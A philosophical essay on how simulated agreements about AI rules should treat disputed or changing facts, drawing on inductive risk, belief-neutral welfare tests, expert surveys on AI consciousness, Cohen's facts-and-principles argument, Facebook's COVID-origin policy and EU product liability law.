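The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. A field can be wrong about a third of its new findings yet almost never wrong about claims that have survived many independent tests. Vickers's test is meant for these well-tested claims.

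Repeating studies helps only if they do not share a flaw. If every early study of oxygen had recorded whether the babies survived and none had examined their eyes, a hundred such studies would not have made doctors any more likely to discover the blindness. Medical routines are also a poor match for Vickers's test, because a doctor can follow a routine for years without being willing to call its benefits an established fact. Reversal rates can also overstate how often accepted treatments fail, since researchers usually retest treatments they have already begun to doubt.

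The parties should therefore treat a single published finding very differently from a claim that passes the test. But failing the test does not make a claim doubtful, because Vickers offers it as a sufficient condition for a fact, not a necessary one. If 80 percent of a field accepts a claim, the evidence may well support a high credence in it, and a party who is certain that it is false is still making a mistake. The evidence standard would correct her certainty, counting the 80 percent as part of the evidence, while the consensus standard would not. This is a good reason to use expert agreement as a guide to the evidence rather than as a separate standard.

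Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. That is sensible for someone who is merely curious, but parties who have to choose a rule cannot always wait, and suspending judgment would not help them decide which risks to take.

Experts have not yet reached consensus on most questions about AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal about one of the main AI research conferences, concedes that experts disagree immensely about AI as it is now, and even more about its future. It responds that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brought them together, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, AI experts largely agree that the risk of openly released models should be measured by how much they *add* to existing risk,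 though they differ on the amount. So the parties can use scientific consensus to decide what an AI tutor should teach about evolution, but they can learn much less from it about the tutor itself.

### How much evidence is enough?

Many philosophers of science think that correcting beliefs cannot be a purely factual task, because of what they call *inductive risk*. Badano (2025), in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries of the Political Forum*, traces the central argument to Richard Rudner, who published it in 1953. Evidence never guarantees a general conclusion, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. To avoid choosing a threshold arbitrarily, she has to consider how bad it would be to accept a false claim and to reject a true one.

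Expected costs make the argument precise. Let $p$ be her credence that the claim is true, $a$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $r$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $pr$. Accepting is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

Suppose the claim is that a new drug is safe. If wrongly calling it safe is 19 times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, a scientist needs a credence above 95 percent to call it safe. If the two errors are equally bad, anything above 50 percent is enough. Two scientists who share all their evidence and both put the probability of safety at 90 percent can still disagree about whether the drug's safety is established, because they disagree about how much worse one error is than the other.

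The scientist could report the 90 percent and leave the decision to others. That removes part of the problem, but scientists make some of the judgments earlier. Badano describes Heather Douglas's example of toxicologists who studied the effects of dioxins on rats. Many slides of the rats' livers showed borderline signs of cancer, and the toxicologists had to classify each as cancerous or not before they could calculate any result. If they counted the doubtful slides as cancerous, dioxins would look more dangerous. Douglas (2017), in *Science, Values, and Citizens*, concludes more generally that science is a continuing process of gathering and criticizing evidence, not a simple repository of facts.

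Minimal idealization leaves the *parties'* values alone, but whoever decides that a claim is well enough established to correct a party's beliefs uses a threshold, and that threshold reflects somebody's view about which mistakes are worse. The choice of threshold matters little for claims such as continental drift, where the credence is so close to 1 that it passes almost any threshold, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether a chemical is toxic or whether an AI system is reliable enough to read scans alone.

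### Whose values may scientists use?

Badano's answer applies to scientists who advise governments. Rawls left them in the background, as people who supply facts to legislators. Badano thinks that this was a mistake. If an advisory committee gives absolute priority to the interests of industry when it decides how much evidence it needs, it may report that a lockdown is no longer necessary, and a government that follows the science will lift it. The committee's values would have settled the policy without anyone defending them in public. Badano would therefore hold advisers to public reason, like legislators, by requiring three things of the values they use:

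- An adviser must be able to present the values without relying on a religion or any other complete view of life. She may not leave something out of a report on genetically modified crops, or put it in, because she believes that such crops pervert the natural order. She may include the risk that a few corporations will come to control agriculture.
- The values must rest on the idea that citizens are free and equal and that society should benefit all of them. An adviser may not treat a disease as unimportant because it mostly kills gay men.
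- Basic rights, liberties and opportunities must have priority over the general good.

He applies the last requirement to a study of science and engineering departments in the United States, which retained 41 percent of their female staff and 47.2 percent of their male staff. Researchers usually call such a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance alone, is below 0.05. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.047. Another, equally accurate here, gave exactly 0.05, where the convention is unclear. Someone who most wants to avoid a false alarm can use the second test and report no significant gap, while someone who most wants to avoid missing discrimination can use the first and report one.

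A false alarm would waste public money, but missing a real disparity would leave women with unequal opportunities. Since opportunities have priority over the general good, Badano concludes that an adviser should report the disparity as significant.

Badano thinks ordinary researchers may use whatever values they like, because universities need room for unusual ideas. But they must disclose their value judgments so that advisers can take account of them. He does not expect the advisers to agree, because his requirements allow them to hold many different conceptions of justice, and two advisers may honestly read the same evidence differently. A committee may therefore have to vote. For these reasons, he gives up Rawls's condition that the science be uncontroversial.

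Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, also bases scientific advice on public reason, but is more concerned with marginalized people. Smith agrees with critics that existing proposals to use "democratic values" in science fail to deal with marginalization, and turns to a feminist account of public reason instead.

Badano's rule is reasonable for a government committee, which has to give a minister one answer, but it makes a hypothetical agreement circular. The parties are supposed to decide for themselves how much unequal opportunities matter compared with higher taxes. If an adviser has already used an answer to that question to decide what to tell them, she has made part of the agreement for them. A party who puts more weight on taxes could fairly complain that the adviser had corrected his beliefs using values he does not share.

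Whoever runs the procedure can check whether the choice of test matters by running it twice, once with each test. If the parties choose the same rule both times, they can ignore the difference between 0.047 and 0.05. Otherwise, they need to see the retention figures and both p-values so that they can decide for themselves which error would be worse.

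## What can the parties agree on while the evidence is disputed?

People often need a rule before scientists have settled the facts it depends on. Someone who simulates an agreement at that stage can treat a disputed claim in at least four ways:

- leave each party with the belief she already has;
- give all the parties the same credence;
- give them the whole range of credences that the evidence allows;
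- let them use only hedged claims, such as "the drug works in rats", which people on both sides can accept.

Leaving people's beliefs as they are can lead them to agree on rules that are bad for them, even though it looks like the most modest choice because nobody has to decide who is right.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Suppose two school districts, A and B, disagree about whether an AI tutor improves test scores. A study will settle the question next year. Someone proposes a rule that moves 10 from B's budget to A's if the tutor works, and 10 from A's budget to B's if it doesn't. Running the scheme costs each district 1. Officials in district A have a credence of 0.9 that the tutor works, so they expect to gain

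$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 - 1 = 7.$$

Officials in district B think there is only a 0.1 chance that it works. They do the same calculation with the roles reversed and also expect to gain 7. If the parties keep their beliefs, they will accept the rule unanimously.

But the rule only transfers money between the districts, and it costs 2 to run. One district will end up with 9 more and the other with 11 less. If both had the same credence $p$ that the tutor works, A would expect to gain $20p - 11$ and B would expect to gain $9 - 20p$. These always sum to $-2$, so the districts could not both expect to gain.

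In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some hope the bridge will bring in foreign goods and customs that replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks an international organization should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge. He assumes that everyone is rational, so a procedure that removed only inconsistencies would leave such agreements in place.

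Two districts that actually want to bet may be entitled to, since they would have made the bet themselves. In a hypothetical agreement, nobody has consented to anything, so only the parties' reasons can support a rule. Scanlon did not let a party base an objection on a false belief, even a reasonable one, and it would be strange to let her base an acceptance on one. One party would be doing so here, because either A or B is confident of something false.

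### Telling a bet from a bargain

One could refuse to count any agreement between people whose beliefs differ, but that would rule out many sensible bargains. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a narrower test. On their definition, a new arrangement is a *no-betting Pareto* improvement on the old one if two conditions hold:

1. Everyone it affects prefers the new arrangement, given her own beliefs.
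2. There is at least one set of beliefs such that, if everyone affected held it, they would all still prefer the new arrangement.

The tutor rule meets the first condition and fails the second, because A gains only if $p$ is above 0.55 and B gains only if it is below 0.45.

Suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will net \$10 million if it succeeds and lose \$1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success, but she won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30 percent. He offers the \$1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average if $5p > 1 - p$, which holds when the chance of success, $p$, is above one in six. Agnes gains on average if there is any chance of success. They disagree about the odds, but their deal doesn't depend on the disagreement, so it passes the test.

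The test is convenient for simulated agreements because it requires knowing only what each party stands to gain or lose in each case, so nobody has to find out how confident each party is.

The test is also very permissive. Gilboa and colleagues describe Abigail and Bart, who each have 2 and can invest it in a joint project with three possible results. Abigail gets 3 and Bart nothing, Bart gets 3 and Abigail nothing, or both get 4. Each is certain of being the one who gets 3. Their deal passes because both would accept it if they shared the belief that the three results are equally likely, even though neither thinks they could both get 4. The defense is that people who are plainly wrong about something may also be wrong where they agree. But Gilboa and colleagues admit that any bet could be made to pass by adding a possible outcome that brings everyone eternal bliss. An agreement about AI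 should therefore require evidence for the shared belief, to exclude such invented outcomes.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow contained natural down. Joe's credence that it did was 0.9, and Bob's was 0.1. The loser would pay the winner \$100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay \$50 to replace it. Each expected to gain \$35. An observer who doesn't know who is right can still see that the bet will transfer \$100 from one to the other and destroy a good pillow.

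Under their *belief-neutral* test, an arrangement is inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The reasonable beliefs are the parties' own beliefs and every mixture of them. The tutor rule is inefficient at every credence from 0.1 to 0.9, since the districts could always save the 2 it costs to run.

But the better alternative may differ for each belief. If Joe is right about the odds, Bob could give him \$80 and leave the pillow alone. Bob would not agree to that, because he thinks he will win. So the test can show that a rule is wasteful without finding another rule that both parties would accept. This is one reason Gilboa and colleagues insist on naming a single alternative that everyone prefers.

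The test often gives no answer. Suppose Bob is 90 percent sure that the pillow contains poison, and getting a poisoned pillow away from the public is worth \$100. The bet then does more good than harm by Bob's estimate but not by Joe's. Many disputes about AI resemble this one, because whether a precaution is wasteful depends on who is right about the danger.

The parties may agree on an overall rate of error while disputing their individual risks. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who all know the average accident rate but each think that accidents happen to other people. Suppose 100 hospitals know that an AI system will make a disastrous error at ten of them, at a cost of 100 each time. Paying a radiologist to check the scans would cost each hospital 5 and prevent the error. But every hospital puts its own risk at 2 percent, so it expects to lose only 2 and refuses to pay. Together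 they lose 1,000 to save 500. If nobody may reject the overall rate, the parties can see that the hospitals are too optimistic on average without having to decide which ones are wrong.

### One credence for everyone

Giving all the parties the same credence prevents bets like the one between the school districts. An average of their estimates, the obvious choice for that credence, can be badly wrong even when all the estimates are the same.

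Mongin shows this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Say that one ball in a hundred is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, counting zero as even. Both answer 1 percent, so the average is also 1 percent. But a person would give that answer only if she had drawn a white ball, because the total would then be even only if the other person had drawn one too. Both must therefore have drawn white balls, and two is even, so the correct probability is 100 percent.

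If two AI companies have each run unpublished tests on the chatbot, the parties should see the tests before anyone averages the companies' opinions.

People can still disagree after they have pooled all their evidence and responded to it correctly, because they started with different credences. Suppose the tests produced a result that is three times as likely if the chatbot has no feelings as if it has them. Someone who started with a credence of 0.9 that it has feelings should now have 0.75. Someone who started with 0.5 should have 0.25, and someone who started with 0.1 should have about 0.04.

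*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a statistical model that estimates the probability that a system is conscious. It combines rival perspectives on consciousness and gives more weight to those that experts find plausible. On some of these perspectives, the evidence favors consciousness in large language models. The model's makers explain in *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness* that they do not endorse its probabilities, because these can vary significantly with the starting point. They are more confident in its comparisons between systems and in its measure of how far the evidence should move people's opinions.

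A simulated party who receives a credence of 0.2 therefore receives somebody's prior along with the evidence, and she could fairly ask why the prior was not her own.

### A range for the chatbot rule

The parties may not need to agree on a single figure for $p$, the credence that the chatbot has feelings. In the invented loss table for the chatbot, the expected loss is $60(1-p)$ with full protection, $100p$ with no protection, and 10 with precautions, whatever $p$ is. Precautions therefore have the lowest expected loss for any $p$ between 0.1 and about 0.83.

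| Rule | Expected loss at 0.02 | At 0.15 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 58.8 | 51 | 24 |
| No protection | 2 | 15 | 60 |
| Cheap precautions | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If reasonable estimates of the probability that the chatbot has feelings run from 0.15 to 0.6, any estimate in that range supports precautions. Users who think it probably feels nothing and users who think it probably feels something can therefore adopt the same rule without settling their disagreement.

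Mongin considers a principle under which a shared preference counts only if people also agree about which possibilities are more likely. These two users don't, so their agreement would not count, though Mongin eventually gives up the principle because of the urn example. Unlike the school districts, either user could adopt the other's credence and still want precautions. When everyone would keep their preference under every reasonable credence, disagreement about the credence gives nobody a reason to object.

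Now suppose the reasonable estimates start at 0.02. Offering no protection is best at the bottom of the range and taking precautions is best at the top, so the parties need a further rule for choosing.

The parties could agree to choose the option with the smallest maximum *regret*, where regret is the difference between an option's expected loss and the lowest expected loss available at the same credence. If credences range from 0.02 to 0.6, the maximum regret is 8 for precautions, 50 for no protection and 56.8 for full protection, so this rule favors precautions. The parties could instead choose the option with the lowest maximum expected loss. That rule also favors precautions here, whose maximum is 10, compared with about 60 for each of the other options.

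The two candidate rules sometimes favor different choices. If the range runs from 0.02 to 0.15, the greatest regret is 5 for no protection and 8 for precautions, so the regret rule favors no protection. But the expected loss could be as high as 15 for no protection, compared with 10 for precautions, so anyone who wants to limit the worst expected loss will choose precautions.

Evidence can't settle which of these rules to use, because the choice depends on values. People who prefer the regret rule don't want to accept a large burden for a precaution that may prove pointless, while people who prefer the other rule care more about avoiding the worst expected result. Like the disagreement over how much evidence is enough, this choice is left to the parties under minimal idealization.

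Contractualists may like a version that Gilboa and colleagues attribute to Blume and others. It judges each option by the expected position of whoever does worst, using the least favorable beliefs in the range. This protects the individual with the most to lose, but the most alarming estimate determines the result, so the choice of which estimates to include matters a great deal.

### What experts believe about AI consciousness

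In surveys, most experts have doubted that the AI systems of the day were conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 82.42 percent of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 3.39 percent accepted or leaned toward it. The systems of 2020 could do much less than today's chatbots.

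These figures are shares of people, not credences. Suppose 3 percent of experts have a credence of 0.8. If all the others have 0.01, the average is about 0.03, and the best rule for chatbots is no protection. If the others have 0.3, the average is a little above 0.3, and the best rule is to take precautions. The share of experts who say yes might be 3 percent in both cases.

Other researchers have asked for probabilities directly. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that the researchers gave a median probability of 1 percent that AI systems with subjective experience already existed in 2024, 25 percent that they would exist by 2034, and 70 percent that they would exist by 2100.

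*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20 percent chance that they will exist by 2030 and a 65 percent chance by 2100. Caviola explained in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that few people study the subject professionally, so the sample mixed specialists with philosophers of mind, AI experts and forecasters.

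In the invented table, no protection is the better choice at a median of 1 percent, and precautions are better at 20 or 25 percent. None of these figures applies directly to the chatbot, because the experts were asked about AI systems in general. The chance that a particular chatbot has feelings cannot be higher than the chance that at least one AI system does. The surveys also do not show that the experts have much basis for their numbers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that neither the experts nor anyone else knows whether AI systems will be conscious.

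### Which opinions belong in the range?

If every opinion counts, estimates of the probability that the chatbot suffers will range from 0 to 1, because one user is certain that it is a mere machine and another is certain that it suffers. No rule is best across that whole range. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, suggests narrowing the range by asking which views fall inside a "zone of reasonable disagreement". Roughly, a view belongs in the zone if serious evidence or argument supports it and its defenders will respond to new evidence. Birch then wants governments to consider whether a being's sentience is a realistic possibility, and panels of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate.

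This works better than counting how many people hold each view, because it keeps popular dogmas out of the zone and lets in unpopular theories that have good evidence. It would probably admit both the view that only living things can have feelings and the view that the right kind of information processing is enough for feelings.

Birch's zone identifies the theories to consider, but the parties also need a range of credences. Suppose that the chatbot has no chance of having feelings on the biological view and a 60 percent chance on the other. Someone who fully accepts the biological view will have a credence of 0. If both views are reasonable, it seems overconfident to dismiss either one completely, so the parties might have to give each some minimum weight. With a minimum of 25 percent, the range runs from $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ to $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, and precautions are best throughout.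 With a minimum of 10 percent, it runs from 0.06 to 0.54, and precautions are no longer best throughout. The zone doesn't set this minimum, so somebody has to choose it. Experts' track records are little help, because nobody has been able to check a prediction about a machine's feelings.

The parties may even disagree about what the possibilities are. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) objects that people ask whether "the AI" is afraid without saying whether they mean the trained model, one run of it on one computer, or the character that appears in the conversation. Some philosophers think the character could have a mind, and others look for experience only in the computation that produces it. If the parties are weighing these views, "the chatbot has feelings" is several claims, and each may call for a different precaution. Letting the chatbot end an abusive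 conversation might help a character that exists only in that conversation, or it might end the character. The tests by Gilboa and colleagues and Brunnermeier and colleagues both assume an agreed list of possibilities, so someone has to settle that list before applying them.

### Claims that both sides can accept

Scientists who disagree about a bold claim may still agree on a weaker one. They can say that something *may* happen, give a range, or state their assumptions. Ward and Creel's *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2024) defends this practice as a contribution to public justification. On their view, people may use a scientific claim to justify a policy if standards of evaluation that everyone shares support the claim, or would support it with enough information, even if not all the scientists accept it.

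Their example is a drug for Parkinson's disease that has done well in rodents. Some researchers won't say that it slows the disease until they know how the drug works, and they distrust inferences from rodents to people. Others find such caution excessive. Both groups can accept that the drug slows the disease by four to six weeks in a rodent model, and that it slows Parkinson's disease *if* patients respond as rats do.

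Ward and Creel prefer shared standards to consensus partly because funding can influence when researchers agree. The tobacco industry paid researchers to confuse the evidence on lung cancer, which delayed a consensus long after governments had good reason to act. An industry can also fund research that leads to agreement too early about a profitable drug. A standard that required consensus would exclude the claim about smoking during the delay but accept the premature claim about the drug.

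The philosopher Gregor Betz hoped that enough hedging would make scientific claims as certain as "coal burns", so that scientists would no longer need to judge which errors are worse. Ward and Creel answer that such claims would rarely be useful. A climate scientist might have to report that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, a range too wide for any government to plan for.

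"The chatbot may have feelings" has the same defect, since people with credences of 0.001 and 0.999 could both accept it. A conditional claim doesn't help much either, because the parties might agree that the chatbot probably has feelings if information processing is enough for feelings, but disagree about whether it is enough. They could choose a rule if they agreed that the evidence supports no credence below 0.1 or above 0.83. Users with credences of 0.15 and 0.6 could both accept that claim, and it is just strong enough to show that precautions have the lowest expected loss. Someone with a credence of 0.02 would reject it, so hedging cannot produce agreement here unless the evidence excludes such low estimates.

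Ward and Creel accept that hedging sometimes only passes the problem on to whoever has to make the decision. But they think officials have better ways to deal with it than scientists do, such as postponing the decision, choosing at random or putting it to a vote. At least people can then see that the evidence did not settle the question. In the chatbot's case, however, postponement is not neutral, because until there is a rule, users may treat the chatbot as they like, just as the lax rule would allow.

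## Should a principle for an AI system contain facts that may change?

A rule adopted while the science is unsettled may stay in force long after the science changes. Suppose the parties are deciding what an AI system should tell people about a new vaccine. They could instruct it to "say that the vaccine is safe" or to "say what current evidence supports about the vaccine's safety". Today the two instructions produce the same answer. If a study next year links the vaccine to a heart condition, a system following the first will keep reassuring people until someone rewrites the instruction, while a system following the second should change its answer without a rewrite.

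The first instruction contains a fact, while the second gives only a standard. But nobody can tell from the second what the system will say, and the system's answer depends on who interprets the evidence. A third version, "say whether the vaccine is safe", refers to the truth rather than the evidence. A system can follow it only by relying on evidence, so in practice it would work much like the second.

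An instruction that names a standard also looks easier to agree on, since even someone who distrusts the vaccine could accept it. If a well-known argument in political philosophy is right, the parties could go further and agree on a principle that depends on no facts.

### Cohen's argument

G. A. Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that anyone who supports a principle by citing a fact also relies on some principle that no fact supports. By a principle he meant a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact was any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. As Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets it out, the argument has three premises:

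1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person could go on holding even if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The series of explanations does not go on forever.

The series therefore ends in a principle that rests on no fact. Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, goes through Cohen's own example. Someone thinks people should keep their promises because otherwise those who rely on the promises cannot pursue their projects. That fact matters to her only because she also thinks we should help people pursue their projects. She may believe this because people need projects to be happy. In that case she also thinks we should promote people's happiness, and she may hold that principle without basing it on any fact.

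The vaccine instruction has a similar structure. A developer tells its system to call the vaccine safe because large trials found no serious harm. The trials matter because the system should say what the evidence supports about medicines. It should do that because people who know the evidence make medical choices that better suit their own aims, and we should help them do so.

If the trials turn out to be flawed, the developer has to give up the first instruction but can keep the rest. A more basic principle lies behind "Say what the evidence supports", because the developer would have a reason to drop that instruction if psychologists found that summaries of evidence usually led people to choose worse. An instruction that names a standard still depends on a fact about how people use information, but that is less likely to change than a fact about one vaccine.

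In *Cohen to the Rescue!* (2008), Thomas Pogge distinguishes two ways a principle can be sensitive to facts. Its content may refer to facts, or it may apply only if certain facts hold. The principle "Say what current evidence supports" is sensitive to facts in the first way, but it doesn't assume that the evidence will favor the vaccine.

### Does the series really end there?

Ypi (2012), in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, objects that Cohen's premises lead to an infinite regress. Cohen holds that a fact cannot explain by itself why it supports a principle. If principles cannot explain themselves either, each one needs another to explain it, without end. Cohen answered that a person whose reasons never ended would not clearly grasp why she held her principles. Ypi doubts that this is enough to stop the regress.

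Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, defends Cohen by treating the extra principle as a missing premise. "Trials found no serious harm" does not by itself imply that anyone should say anything. Adding "say what the evidence supports" makes the inference valid, so it needs no further premise. One can still ask why somebody accepts that principle, but Cohen's argument doesn't require the answer to be another principle.

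Rossi also discusses David Miller's objection that even a basic principle seems to depend on a fact about what is possible. "Respect people's will", for example, makes sense only if people can will things. Cohen replied that "frustrate people's will" depends on the same fact, and that a fact that supports opposite principles equally is not a reason for either. Rossi is not satisfied with this reply, because a fact could be part of the case for each of several incompatible principles, just as one principle can support different actions in different circumstances.

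Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, accept that the series ends in a principle resting on no fact, but deny that this principle must direct people's actions. They suggest it could be a rule of method for choosing other principles, such as a rule against assuming more than we can plausibly claim to know. Cohen had anticipated this reply, and thought that a procedure like Rawls's depends on treating people as free and equal, which is already a moral commitment. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that people who cannot prove their moral views to each other could adopt freedom and equality simply as the only starting point that none of them can reasonably dispute.

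Their rule is very close to the evidence standard, which on this view would belong at the foundation of the agreement. A defender of the truth standard could ask why the limits of our knowledge should restrict what is right. The most natural answer is that nobody should impose a claim on others without being able to justify it to them, but that again sounds like a moral principle.

Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, thinks philosophers should begin with judgments that assume ordinary facts, because people are surest of those. Cohen had admitted that it is bewildering to ask what principles would suit adults who were otherwise like us but lived for only 24 hours. In a comment on Mandle's essay, Tom Hurka answered that Cohen was talking about what explains a principle, not how people discover it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered gravity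 by watching things fall. The parties could likewise work back to a basic principle from cases they feel sure about.

Cohen's conclusion still allows AI developers to rely on facts, because he distinguished basic principles from *rules of regulation*. People adopt rules of regulation for their effects, so they need facts to choose them well. An instruction that a company trains into a model is a rule of this kind. Bertram thinks most followers of Rawls could accept a similar distinction, since the principles that matter most in practice are the ones that depend on facts.

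The developer still benefits from knowing which principle each fact serves. Johannsen's example is the once common assumption that governments cannot change people's natural abilities. While that assumption held, egalitarians who think unequal abilities are unfair in themselves could support the same policies as those who object only to their social effects. Genetic technology may make the assumption false. The two groups will then want different policies, and someone who remembered only the old policy would not know how to revise it.

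### What the last principle leaves out

One user may be certain that a chatbot suffers, and another may be certain that it doesn't. Both can accept the principle "do not cause needless suffering" without resolving the scientific question, but they still won't know whether anyone may insult the chatbot for fun.

Rossi argues that Cohen's approach has this problem generally. Cohen accepted several basic values and offered no method for trading them off. For example, he judged the British council tax, which charges households by broad property bands, inconsistent with the principle that "the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens". Rossi points out that Cohen relied on further intuitions about cases to reach this judgment, rather than deducing it from the principle. Parties who agree to avoid needless suffering and to respect users' freedom would similarly have to make a new judgment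 each time the two conflicted.

Abstract wording can also hide a disagreement. A creationist may accept "teach what the evidence supports" because he expects the evidence to favor creation. Like the people in Mongin's bridge example, he and the biologists would accept the same thing for incompatible reasons.

A conditional rule gives more guidance. Using the invented losses for the chatbot, the parties could agree to offer no protection if the credence that it has feelings is below 0.1, take minor precautions from 0.1 to about 0.83, and give full protection above that. Both users could accept this schedule without agreeing on the credence. They would still have to agree on the losses, which depend partly on facts such as how much the precautions inconvenience people. Only the credence would be left to settle later, and no one could apply the rule until someone supplied it.

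### Letting facts in by stages

Rawls brought facts into an agreement in stages. His parties first choose principles of justice behind the veil of ignorance, knowing only general facts. As the Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice as Fairness* explains, they learn about their society's political and economic circumstances before they write a constitution, and they learn more before they make laws. At the fourth stage, they have all the available information and apply the rules to particular cases.

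An AI system has rough counterparts to these stages. The last two are *training*, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and *retrieval*, in which it looks up documents while answering a question.

| Rawls's stage | Counterpart in an AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of justice | General principles | Say what current evidence supports |
| Constitution | Detailed guidelines | Prefer controlled trials to doctors' impressions |
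| Laws and policies | Training | The model learns standard treatments from medical texts |
| Particular cases | Information retrieved in use | The model finds a study from this month |

If a model trained on the medical texts of 1953 were asked about the oxygen case in 1954, it would recommend high oxygen unless it had retrieval, because "current" evidence would mean the evidence available when its training ended. With retrieval, it could find the new study, and the guidelines would then have to specify how far one study can outweigh standard practice. If they required a second study before the model could even mention the danger, more children might go blind.

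The comparison is weakest at the training stage. A legislature knows what a law says and can repeal it, but developers cannot so easily find and remove a belief that a model picked up from millions of documents. Training texts also mix facts that belong at different stages, so a model can learn last year's dosage for a drug alongside general knowledge about how drugs work.

Rawls's order is still useful because a later stage can't overturn an earlier one. A judge who learns new facts about a case may decide it differently, but she may not amend the constitution. Likewise, a model that retrieves a good study should change what it says about oxygen, but it should not change its principles when it retrieves a web page with instructions to ignore the evidence.

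### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

A 2021 policy change at Facebook shows what can happen when a rule contains a disputed fact. Updates to Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) record that on February 8 the company expanded the false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines that it removed from Facebook and Instagram to include the claim that the virus was man-made or manufactured. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*, the company said it had consulted leading health organizations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), which had debunked the claim.

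On May 26, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim, though it did not say the claim was true. The company cited ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus and consultation with public health experts. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) noted that the change came as President Biden announced he had ordered aides to look into the question.

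Whether the rule was wrong in February or only became wrong in May depends on the standard.

Under the truth standard, the factual basis of Facebook's rule did not change on May 26, because it depends only on where the virus came from. If somebody made the virus, Facebook was removing true statements from the first day. If nobody did, the claim was as false in May as in February, and the investigations did not make the rule any worse, though removing a false claim may still be a bad policy for other reasons.

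The evidence standard requires comparing what people could know in February with what they could know in May. An announcement that someone will investigate a claim is at most weak evidence for it. If the evidence left the question open in May, and researchers had learned little since February, then it was already open in February and Facebook should not have treated it as closed. Anyone who thinks the rule was right at first needs to identify the evidence that appeared in between.

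Facebook's decisions are easiest to defend under the consensus standard. If the experts agreed in February and no longer did in May, the company was right both to adopt the rule and to drop it. But this depends on who counts as an expert. Health organizations know a great deal about controlling epidemics, but people who study viral genomes are better placed to judge where a virus came from.

Facebook could have adopted a conditional rule instead, such as "remove claims that leading health organizations have debunked". Facebook would not have needed to amend that rule in May, but the rule would have led to the same removals in February. The conditional wording would therefore have made the mistake easier to correct without preventing it.

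A rule about what users may post also needs stronger evidence than a rule about what an AI system says. People can still dispute a system's statement that the evidence favors a natural origin, but a company that deletes their posts may remove the objections that would have led someone to re-examine the evidence.

The relevant facts can also vary between places. Fortune (2022) reported that by July 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, had removed 25 million pieces of content about COVID-19 and was asking whether it still needed such a strict policy. The company pointed out that life was returning to normal in many countries with high vaccination rates, but not everywhere. A principle that contained facts about one country in one month would have suited few of Meta's users.

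### The state of knowledge in product liability law

For decades, European law has used a standard tied to the evidence available at a particular time. Under the 1985 directive on defective products, an injured person does not have to prove that the producer was at fault. But the producer is not liable if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

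In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice held that this defense depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what a particular producer knew or could have known, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The law presumes that the producer was informed. The court also required that the knowledge was accessible at the time. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, illustrated this limit by contrasting an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research that was much harder to find, according to Mondaq.

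Under this test, a company selling oxygen equipment in 1954 could not have excused itself by saying it had missed the latest medical journal. Before the study, the company would have had a better defense, but would still have had to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger with the knowledge then available. The test is stricter than asking what the evidence supported at the time, because a defect may be discoverable before anyone has looked for it.

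Knowing about a risk in general can also weaken or defeat the defense. *Litigation Letter* describes an English case brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Both sides accepted that people already knew the virus existed in donated blood. Suppliers who know this can hardly claim that the danger was undiscoverable, even if they cannot tell which bags are infected.

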